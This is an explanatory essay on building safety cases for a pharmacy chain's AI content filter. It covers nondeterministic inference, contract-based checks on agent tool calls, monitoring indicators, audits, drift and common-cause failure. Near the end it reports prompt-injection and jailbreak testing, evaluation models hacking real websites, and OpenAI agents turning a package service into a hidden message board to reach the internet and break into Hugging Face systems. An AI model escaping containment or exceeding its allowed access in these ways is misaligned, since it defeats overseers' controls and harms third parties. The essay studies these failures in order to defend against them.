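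That variation comes from rounding. Computers store most of a network's values with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, argues that the same input usually gives different results because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that number of requests. The last digits of one customer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The article argues that a common alternative explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU)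 finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results each time.

Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

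Replacing the GPU routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, made all 1,000 answers match. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions that give repeatable answers. The answers can still change with a different GPU or software version.

Other developers have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, but only one in every test in deterministic mode. Speed remains the main obstacle. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed repeatable results cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference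 for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text, so that the faster standard routines mostly give repeatable results.

### Scores close to the threshold

For a filter that reads a single score, these differences usually don't change the verdict unless the score is very close to the threshold. Suppose the pharmacy's filter calculates *z* = 1.388 for a request when the server is quiet and 1.385 when it is busy. The filter's last step turns these into scores of 0.8003 and 0.7998. With a threshold of 0.80, the system blocks the request when the server is quiet and lets it through when the server is busy. A request that scores 0.95 would get the same verdict both times.

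The chain could measure the largest change in score across batch sizes and lower the threshold by at least that much. If no score moved by more than 0.001 in testing, a threshold of 0.799 would catch anything that had scored 0.80 in the test, assuming the testing had found the largest change. This would cause a few extra false alarms. A filter that reasons in writing before giving a verdict is probably more sensitive to batch size, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

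In a related case, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four small language models refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the answers to 18–28% of requests fell into more than one category (refusal, partial help or full help). At temperature zero, the figure was still about 5–12%. Some of this variation came from the language model that judged the answers. Inconsistent judging alone accounted for at least nine of one tested model's 81 changes at temperature zero.

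The answers changed mostly on requests where it is unclear what counts as harmful. In Larsen's exploratory breakdown, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a request's 20 answers fell into the same category. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable, but with so few requests the true share could be as high as 18%, which limits how much reassurance a pharmacy can take from the result.

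### Repeatable mistakes

Making the filter repeatable would not make it safe, because a repeatable filter that misses a request once will miss it every time. Functional safety engineers are used to failures of this kind. ISO/IEC TR 5469, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause".

Randomness has its own weakness because a person can retry a blocked request. If a filter has a 95% chance of blocking a particular request on each independent try, the chance that it blocks all 50 tries is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%.

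A repeatable filter that blocks 95% of wordings does much better than the random filter against plain repetition. Someone who sends one wording 50 times has only a 5% chance of success, because all 50 tries get the same verdict. But this advantage disappears if the person tries 50 different wordings with unrelated verdicts, which brings the chance of success back to 92%. A successful wording also works for everyone who copies it. With the random filter, each copier would be blocked 19 times on average before succeeding, which would give the chain a chance to detect the attempts.

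Both filters have the same miss rate, because that rate also depends on which requests arrive. The repeatable filter's chance of missing any particular request is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which request will come next, so even a completely repeatable program has a probability of failure.

Aviation already requires conventional control software to meet a failure limit, and making the software repeatable does not satisfy that requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the limit for commercial aircraft as about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, and the software has to meet its share of it.

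TR 5469 likewise recommends assessing learned components as mathematical models with probabilistic behaviour, while noting that many are deterministic once trained. It also suggests that rare events with severe consequences should appear in the input data in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. For the pharmacy, that would mean testing many more lethal-dose requests than customers send. The overall result would be weighted by risk, so the team could not report it as the miss rate in daily traffic.

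### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes other evidence easier to collect and check. When a repeatable filter fails a test, an engineer can reproduce the failure, change something and see whether the change fixed it. If the failure is intermittent, a successful retest is weak evidence that the change fixed it.

Comparing two versions of a filter is also harder when verdicts vary between runs. Suppose the vendor replaces version 4.2 with 4.3, and 12 verdicts change on the pharmacy's 5,000 test requests. If the filter is repeatable, the new version caused all 12 changes. If it isn't, the team should first run version 4.2 twice to see how many verdicts change without an update, because ordinary variation might change ten.

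After an incident, investigators want to replay the request that got through. They need the exact text, the filter version, the threshold and the software settings. If the filter is not batch-invariant, they may also need to know how the server grouped that request with others, which few operators are likely to record. For rule engines, Data443 recommends logging the caller, the call's full arguments, the decision, the rule that applied, the time and the engine version. Most of that list would suit a learned filter too, with the score and threshold in place of the rule.

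Repeatability can also help an auditor check which filter a vendor is running. According to *DiFR* (2025), if the model, software and device are fixed and the inference is deterministic, a verifier can run the model once and check for an exact match. The pharmacy could use this to support its assumption that the deployed filter is the tested one. *DiFR* notes that real deployments often mix GPU types and software, so small differences in the scores would not prove that the vendor had changed the model.

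If the chain uses deterministic mode only for testing, the live system will do slightly different arithmetic from the tested one, and requests near the threshold could get different verdicts. The team should run some of the tests in the live configuration to find out how many verdicts change.

### Written rules for an agent's actions

Rule-based checks work best when the harm comes from an action that software can measure. Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant issue refunds. The language model issues one by making a tool call, a structured request to another program. The request includes the customer's account and an amount, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any amount above £50. The rule is repeatable, anyone can read it, and it works the same way however the customer persuaded the assistant to ask for the refund.

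The policy works only if every refund passes through the gateway. AWS says its gateway blocks everything by default and enforces policies on all tool traffic routed through it. If a developer connects the assistant directly to the payment system, those calls bypass the policy. The chain could prevent this by setting the payment system to refuse any call that does not come from the gateway, and then test whether calls can still bypass the gateway.

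The rule also has to set the right limit. A limit of £50 per refund permits ten refunds of £50. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes policies that depend on earlier events, including a cap on the total amount in a session and human approval for high-value actions. A cap per session would still let a customer get refunds up to the cap in each of ten sessions, unless another rule limited the account's total.

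### Contracts over a sequence of actions

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, for instance that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and a guarantee about what the agent will do if the assumption holds. Separating the two helps an investigator tell whether the agent or its surroundings caused a violation.

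The building blocks are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is calling the refund tool and whether the amount is at most $42. Temporal logic combines these tests into requirements about order. One of the paper's examples requires an approval, forbids refunds before it and sets a limit of $42, which can be written as

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". The system treats the formula as a machine with a few states, such as "not yet approved" and "approved", and updates the state after each action. If a proposed action would break the contract, the system rejects it before the tool runs and leaves the state unchanged.

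| Proposed action | State before | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $30 | Not yet approved | Block |
| Obtain approval | Not yet approved | Allow, and move to "approved" |
| Refund $50 | Approved | Block |
| Refund $42 | Approved | Allow |

Blocking actions cannot enforce every requirement. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, no single action breaks the rule, because the confirmation could always come later. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not send the confirmation.

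Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven settings, with 40 tasks in each. The same language model acted as the agent throughout.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
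| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. This helps a safety case because the evidence about blocking is more likely to remain valid when the vendor updates the language model. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the basis for ContrAgent, so an independent replication would be useful.

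Repeatable rules can still fail. In another of their results, the same contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe sessions recorded from 23 language models. Correcting the most influential of the yes-or-no tests would have raised this by just 0.3 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to situations the contracts did not cover. Rerunning the check on those sessions would give the same wrong verdict.

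The researchers also replayed recorded attacks in which hidden text in an email or search result is meant to redirect the agent. Contracts built without any information about these attacks reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. A real deployment might do worse, because the rules used the benchmark's record of each task's legitimate actions. A version built using the attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks and describe the result as only a diagnostic.

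Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some succeeded through the text of the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls cannot block. The pharmacy's main hazard is of this kind, since an answer about poisoning can do harm without any refund or order. Xiao and colleagues say such harms need a separate check on content.

Data443 also concedes that rules cannot fully assess language, but it recommends using language models for this only in an advisory role, without the ability to block. That may be reasonable for checking the tone of an email, but it would leave the pharmacy without automatic protection against its most serious hazard.

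### Where translation brings the uncertainty back

Somebody has to turn a policy written in English into formal rules, and vendors increasingly use a language model to do it. In ContrAgent, a model drafts the formula, ordinary code connects it to the fixed list of tests, and the system translates the result back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues used only rules that people had inspected, and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) also describes a feature that automatically converts natural language into Cedar, the company's policy language.

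If the pharmacy's policy permits refunds of up to £50 a day and the model writes a rule for £50 per refund, the engine will enforce the wrong limit every time. But the model translates the policy only once, before deployment, so a reviewer can read and test the rule. The risk is much harder to control when a model translates every new message while the system is running.

Automated-reasoning checks work in this second way. The operator expresses its policy as logical rules. For each reply, language models translate the text into logical statements, and a conventional program then checks whether they are consistent with the rules. This final step can be a proof. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to test the rules and the accuracy of the translation separately, which is good advice because the proof covers neither.

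Suppose the pharmacy's rule is that an adult may take no more than 4,000 mg of paracetamol in 24 hours. The assistant writes, "Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours." That allows six doses, or 6,000 mg, so the check should reject it. But if the translating model renders "every four hours" as "four times a day", it gives the reasoning program a total of 4,000 mg. The program then correctly proves that this is within the limit, and the customer receives dangerous advice.

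AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. A proof that follows from the translated statements has no error rate, so the 99% must describe a larger process that includes steps outside the proof. "Up to" makes the figure a best case, and accuracy at detecting correct responses does not measure the share of wrong responses that the check lets through.

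The pharmacy would need that last figure for its safety case. Its pharmacists could write several hundred replies with wrong doses, phrased as the assistant would normally phrase them, and count how many the check accepts. They should also include ambiguous replies. AWS's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) calls the method "deterministic verification of model outputs", but warns that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations. The instruction "take another dose if the pain comes back", for example, has no definite daily total until someone decides how often the pain will return.

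## What monitoring in operation can and cannot show

The pharmacy chain's tests, red teaming and proofs all rest on assumptions about what customers will send and which version of the filter will be running. After launch, the team monitors the filter to check whether those assumptions still hold, and to limit harm after a miss by finding it and stopping a repeat. Success at one does not ensure success at the other. For example, staff who suspend an abusive account within minutes limit the harm but learn almost nothing about the filter's miss rate.

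### Indicators tied to claims

In slides on UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) write that its safety performance indicators are meant to show whether the system behaves safely, whether the safety case's assumptions are true, and whether field data look as expected.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to fix the case. A 1% rate of missed detections on one camera is not an indicator until someone has worked out how good that camera needs to be. A measurement that supports no claim, such as how smoothly a car corners, is only a performance figure.

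A set for the pharmacy filter could look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Indicator | Claim it belongs to | Threshold | How the claim could fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate by category | Customers' requests still resemble the tested ones | Within 30% of the four-week average | Hazardous requests move to wordings that the filter misses |
| Misses found by audit | The filter misses at most 1.4% of hazardous requests | Fewer than four in 100 days | The audit is too small |
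| Successful appeals | The filter blocks at most 0.5% of permitted requests | Fewer than 50 a day | Most customers give up without appealing |
| Outages | Every request passes through the filter | No answer without a matching verdict | The same fault removes both records |
| Time to patch | The chain stops a repeat within 24 hours | 24 hours from confirmation | Nobody has noticed the miss |

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, distinguish lagging indicators, which record harm that has happened, from leading indicators, which warn of it. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, as in the table's last column, and they suggest a second layer of indicators to catch this. If the pharmacy learned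 of a harmful answer from a complaint, and none of its leading indicators had moved, that would count as evidence against the whole set.

A crossed threshold is not always conclusive either. The 2021 definition gives the example of a car fleet with a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A single incident may be the budgeted one, so the operator has to look at the whole fleet's history. The pharmacy chain tolerates an average of one harmful answer a week. If the true average is exactly one, chance alone would produce two or more harmful answers in about a quarter of weeks, and four or more in about 2%. An alert set at two would therefore give a false alert about once a month, and an alert set at four about once a year.

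### Why the block log does not count misses

The filter stops about 5,099 requests a day, 99 of them hazardous. It misses one hazardous request a day, which the log records in the same way as the roughly 995,000 harmless requests that the filter passes.

Even a complete failure of the filter would be hard to detect from the log. If the filter stopped catching hazardous requests but kept raising its usual false alarms, the daily total would fall from 5,099 to 5,000. Random variation alone would change the total by about 70 from one day to the next, and weekends and flu seasons would change it much more.

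Having pharmacists read a random sample of the passed requests would find few of the misses. If they read 10,000 of the 995,000 requests passed each day, they would have about a 1% chance of including that day's miss, so they would find one roughly every 100 days. At five seconds per request, the reading would take about 14 hours a day.

An audit of this size can detect a collapse in the filter's performance but will usually miss a moderate decline. If the filter missed all 100 hazardous requests a day, the pharmacists would find about one a day. If it missed 3% of them, more than twice the chain's limit, the pharmacists would find an average of three in 100 days. The indicator in the table would then stay below its threshold of four in about two periods out of three.

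### Looking where misses are more likely

The chain can find more misses by searching less evenly, but each method is more likely to find some kinds of miss than others. The figures below are for a filter with 100 misses in 100 days and depend on invented assumptions.

| Method | Requests read per day | Misses found in 100 days | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 10,000 | 1 | Only the readers' own mistakes |
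| Audit weighted by score | 10,000 | 50 | Towards requests that the filter nearly caught |
| Second, slower classifier | about 1,000 | 30 | Towards requests that only the first filter finds harmless |
| Planted test requests | none | none, but gives a miss rate for the planted requests | Towards hazards that staff can imagine |
| Bug bounties and outside reports | a few | unpredictable | Towards whatever people are paid or willing to report |

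For the weighted audit, suppose 5,000 passed requests a day score between 0.60 and the threshold of 0.80, and half of all misses fall in that band. The pharmacists read the whole band and 5,000 random requests from the other 990,000. They find every miss in the band but only about one in 198 of the rest. They can correct for this by counting each miss from outside the band as 198, which gives the right total on average. But in about three quarters of 100-day periods they would find none outside the band and estimate 50 misses instead of 100. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, warns that classifiers often fail silently, with wrong but confident outputs, and this audit is worst at finding those misses.

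A second classifier can be slower and more thorough because no customer is waiting for it. Suppose it catches 80% of hazardous requests in general but only 30% of those that got past the first filter. If the first filter missed 100 hazardous requests in 100 days, the second classifier would find 30 of them. A team that used the 80% rate to estimate the total number of misses would get 37 or 38 instead of 100.

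AI developers already run such layers. A May 2025 report from Anthropic lists offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its real-time filters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models' reasoning uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored.

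Planted requests are the only method in the table where the team knows the right verdict in advance. If pharmacists sent ten hazardous requests a day through ordinary customer accounts, a month without a miss would support a miss rate below 1%, but only for requests like theirs. The method is better at revealing outages, because if somebody switched the filter off, all ten requests would get through on the first day. The pharmacists would need to send the planted requests by every route that customers use and keep them out of the other indicators.

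Bounties and outside reports can reveal jailbreak methods that nobody at the developer thought of. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls below what a novice might pay. But a month without reports may only mean that people who could find a jailbreak were not looking. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels.

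### About 5,000 false alarms a day

Monitoring also produces more alarms than the chain can easily read. The share of flags that are real depends on how common hazardous requests are:

share = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of requests that are hazardous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. With *p* = 0.01%, *d* = 99% and *f* = 0.5%, only 99 of every 5,099 flagged requests (1.9%) are hazardous, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time.

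If each flag took a minute to read, the chain would need 85 hours of reading a day, or about eleven full-time reviewers on duty every day. Even if the filter caught every hazardous request, the share of flags that are real would barely change. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to 0.01%.

Grouping flags by account is an easier way to reduce the review work. Suppose 200,000 customers send five requests each, and false alarms occur at random. Only about 50 customers a day would get two or more false flags. In practice there would be more, because a nurse who asks one alarming question may well ask several. Grouping helps reviewers find people who keep rewording a blocked request and read whatever else those accounts sent, including requests that the filter passed. It would not find a poisoner whose first question passes the filter.

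Software can also review the flags. In OpenAI's system, classifiers pass suspicious activity to an automated investigator, which can page staff. Such an investigator also makes mistakes. If the pharmacy held flagged answers for review instead of blocking them, and the investigator wrongly cleared 5% of the correctly flagged answers, about five hazardous requests a day would be answered, five times as many as the filter misses.

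### Time to detect and time to respond

The harm that a detect-and-respond claim allows depends on both of its times, *D* to notice a miss and *E* to stop a repeat. If a published wording defeats the filter and the assistant gives *h* harmful answers a day, the total is about

harmful answers = *h* × (*D* + *E*)

Suppose *h* is ten, the figure for the pharmacy without its filter. If the chain takes three days to notice and one day to patch, customers get 40 harmful answers. Cutting the patch time to 90 minutes reduces that to about 31. Noticing within six hours and patching in a day reduces it to 12 or 13. The developer in the example safety case retrains its models with newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, which limits *E* but does not address jailbreaks it has not found.

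Several failures at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 went unnoticed for far longer than they took to fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes two from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In one, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. This access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking content. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

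In the other failure, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on those platforms in that time. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. No indicator calculated from the filter's own log could have revealed this, but comparing the number of filter verdicts with a separate system's count of replies sent could have.

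Anthropic later had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything people typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the scan missed. Reading a random sample of the rest would help only a little. If 3,000 sampled exchanges were all harmless, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the harmful share at 0.1%, which could still be 133,000 exchanges.

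A third case concerns containment, not filters. Models in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had unintended access to the internet, and thezvi writes that the company noticed three incidents of models hacking real websites only in a retrospective review. The review missed some affected transcripts. Anthropic reports that it found these in August 2026, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

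Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check, like finding planted requests. But finding all four is compatible with a method that misses up to 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence, and the people who designed the search already knew about these four.

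OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that monitoring a model built for long tasks during limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The pharmacy could copy this by launching the filter in a few branches first and turning each confirmed miss into a new test.

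Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a planned real-time classifier that would block an agent's action, end the task and alert a person. That could reduce *D* and *E* to seconds for the actions it recognises, but a similar intervention at the pharmacy would not undo a harmful answer that a customer has already read.

### Drift in users, models and policy

A filter's miss rate can change even when the filter stays the same. TR 5469 uses "data drift" for inputs that move away from the training data, for instance with the seasons. In the earlier breakdown of the pharmacy's hazardous requests, 5% were in Polish, and the filter missed 7% of those. If the Polish share rose to 20% and plain English fell from 80% to 65%, the overall miss rate would double to 2%, above the chain's limit of 1.4%.

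Software can compare today's traffic with the test data and report a shift, but hazardous requests are only 0.01% of the traffic. If the wording of all of them changed overnight, the overall statistics would look the same. The chain would have to track the wording of confirmed hazardous requests separately, and the filter caught most of those.

The language model behind the filter can change too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on models that other companies update, sometimes without notice. If an update made the pharmacy's model answer 30% of hazardous requests instead of 10%, harmful answers would rise from 0.7 to 2.1 a week, even though the filter would still miss only one hazardous request a day.

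A policy change is a case of what TR 5469 calls "concept drift", where the right output for an input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a machine that now runs faster, so the safe distance for its operator is longer than the one the model learned. If the chain's policy adds veterinary sedatives in March, the filter keeps passing questions about them, and its log shows nothing unusual.

TR 5469 recommends detecting drift and retraining, but cautions that updates need their own safety planning, including how to tell when an update is safe to make and whether it has failed.

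### Which changes void earlier evidence

UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of the system each measurement came from, and to consider updating the indicators whenever they update the software. The pharmacy therefore cannot count a good month with version 4.2 of the filter as a month of evidence about version 4.3.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
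| New filter weights | Test, red-team and proof results for the old version | Every hazard, false alarms, and resistance to attack |
| Higher threshold | Limits on misses and on effort to defeat | Hazardous requests and red teaming |
| Lower threshold | Limits on false alarms | Permitted requests |
| New language | None for the old languages, but none covers the new one | Every hazard in that language, and in mixed-language requests |
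| New tool | The hazard analysis, and any claim that the assistant can only give answers | Tool calls, the rules that limit them, and text returned by the tool |
| New language model | Refusal rates and tests of the output filter on the old model's replies | The model alone, then with both filters |
| New policy | Labels on the affected test requests | Relabelled requests and new ones for the added hazards |

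The threshold needs two rows because lowering it cannot increase misses, so an old upper limit on the miss rate still holds after the threshold is lowered. If the chain kept the scores from its earlier tests, it can also recalculate both error rates without running the filter again.

Frequent patching makes all this harder, because a filter that the vendor retrains every 24 hours is a new version each day. A team could rerun 5,000 automated tests overnight, but it could not repeat hundreds of hours of red teaming. Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose a "continuous-evolution" pattern for frequently updated systems. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The support for this claim comes from a controlled update process with rollback, a comparison with the previous version, and live indicators with alert thresholds.

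Comparing each version only with the one before it can let small increases in the miss rate accumulate undetected. If the tests cannot detect a rise of 0.05 percentage points, 20 updates could add a full percentage point without any update failing the tests. The pharmacy should therefore also compare each version with a fixed limit and repeat the red teaming on a schedule.

### Safety cases that update from live data

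A dynamic safety case links its claims to current measurements, so new data can change a claim's status. If the pharmacists plant 300 requests in a month and the filter misses 12, software could mark the 1.4% claim as defeated, alert the claim's owner and stop the next release. A person would still have to find out why the filter missed those requests and decide whether to repair it or narrow the claim.

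In 2024, Buhl and colleagues identified when and how to update safety cases after deployment as an open research problem. Some researchers now propose automating much of this work. Lee, Zhu and colleagues describe three connected tools: a builder that updates the case after each test, a validator that lets a regulator or auditor check it, and a registry that stores approved versions.

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao turns each piece of evidence into a machine-readable record. Each record holds the property tested, the metric, the result, a description, the test conditions, and a link to the logs with a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file. New weights have a new fingerprint, so old results cannot be applied to them unnoticed. Prototype software combined these records and automatically blocked releases that broke a safety policy.

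The rules for combining records need as much scrutiny as the records. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score. The lower score can still be too high. If two filters catch 80% and 60% of hazardous requests, and the system blocks a request only when both flag it, the system could catch as few as 40%. If it blocks a request when either filter flags it, it catches at least 80%. Software that applied the wrong rule would put a wrong figure into the safety case after every update.

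Automation also can't replace a review of the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, an effort nobody could repeat for a daily patch. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers were concerned that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of them.

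Live data can only test claims that somebody has written down. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, even though the filters there had been off for months. After finding the gap, the company revised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and The Next Web quotes its conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The pharmacy might have a similar gap if its telephone staff typed callers' questions into the assistant through an internal account that skips the filter. To find it, someone would have to list every route to the language model and check that a claim covers each one.

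## How the filter's claim fits into the argument for the whole system

A miss rate describes the filter, but the top claim of the pharmacy's safety case is about people coming to harm. To get from one to the other, the chain has to multiply four quantities:

harm per year = (hazardous requests per year) × P(model answers) × P(filter misses) × P(harm follows)

The assistant receives 100 hazardous requests a day, or 36,500 a year. The model would answer 10% of them and the filter misses 1%, so the first three terms give about 37 harmful replies a year. If one harmful reply in 50 led to an injury (an invented figure), the expected rate would be roughly one injury every 16 months.

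This calculation treats the filter and the model as independent, so it assumes the filter is no more likely to miss a request the model would answer than one the model would refuse. Without that assumption, each probability must be conditional on the steps before it. The third term becomes the chance that the filter misses a hazardous request *given that the model would answer it*, and test reports rarely include that figure.

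### From 37 harmful replies a year to 730

If the filter misses 20% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, two of the ten such requests each day get through, which leads to 730 harmful replies a year instead of 37. A vendor could still have measured a 1% miss rate on test requests, most of which the model would refuse.

In daily use, though, the two figures could not both be true. Two misses a day among 100 hazardous requests already make a miss rate of 2%. If the filter really misses only 1% of the pharmacy's hazardous requests, it lets one through each day, and the total is at most 365 a year even if the model answers every one. In general,

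harmful replies ≤ hazardous requests × (the smaller of the answer rate and the miss rate)

This limit holds however the failures are related, but relying on it requires a much lower miss rate. The chain allows one harmful reply a week. If failures are independent, a miss rate of 1.4% is low enough. Without that assumption, the miss rate has to be below 0.14%, and showing this at 95% confidence requires testing the filter on about 2,100 hazardous requests without a miss.

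Failures can be related even if the filter and the model come from different companies and share nothing, because some requests are harder for both. In this invented breakdown, the overall rates are still 10% and 1%.

| Type of request | Per day | Model answers | Filter misses | Harmful replies a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 2% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Disguised | 10 | 82% | 8.2% | 245 |
| All | 100 | 10% | 1% | about 247 |

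The total is nearly seven times the first estimate, even though the failures within each row are independent. The last term in the formula probably depends on the others too, since people who disguise a question about poisoning may be more likely to act on the answer. That term should also count only the harm the assistant adds, as in the uplift model for misuse.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several layers of protection at once. For a filter and the model it guards, there are at least four likely causes:

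- a shared base model, when the filter is a fine-tuned version of the model it guards or of a close relative
- shared training data, when both learned from the same public collections of harmful requests
- a shared blind spot in the policy, such as veterinary sedatives, which neither the labellers nor the testers thought about
- shared software, like the setting at Anthropic that switched off both the blocking and the logging of its biological filters

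日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which one piece of software undid two barriers. OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet. The agents used an internal service for fetching software packages as a message board by writing files to it, and they reached the internet through the same service. They then broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. An engineer who had multiplied the failure rates of the two barriers would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

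The pharmacy can reduce the overlap through the diversity TR 5469 recommends and by adding layers that use different information, such as the number of flagged requests an account has sent. These choices give reason to expect less dependence, but they don't show how much remains.

### Counting joint failures

The direct evidence is a count of how often both layers fail on the same request. The chain's engineers could take 5,000 hazardous requests, written to resemble the ones customers send, and give each one separately to the filter and to an isolated copy of the language model with no filter. With the rates in the breakdown above, they would get roughly this result:

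| | Filter blocks | Filter misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 4,484 | 16 | 4,500 |
| Model answers | 466 | 34 | 500 |
| Total | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |

If the failures were independent, the engineers would expect both layers to fail on about five requests. Finding 34 is strong evidence that the failures are dependent. Separate tests of the filter and the model would have missed this, because each would have counted only one layer's failures.

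Five misses among the 500 requests that the model answers would be a rate of 1%, but the 95% upper limit would be about 2.1%, which is above the 1.4% that the chain allows. The claim would hold only if the filter missed at most two of the 500.

The count depends on how many times each request is run, because the language model's responses vary randomly. If the model answers a particular request 30% of the time, a single run will usually end in a refusal, but a customer who gets that request past the filter and tries it ten times has a 97% chance of getting an answer. The engineers should run each request several times and report results for one try and for ten.

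Live traffic can fill in only half of the table. The filter catches about 99 hazardous requests a day. Once reviewers separate these from the 5,000 false alarms, the engineers can replay them to the isolated model and see how many it would have answered. But joint failures are in the other column, among the requests the filter misses, and the random audit described earlier finds about one miss every 100 days.

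### Contracts between layers

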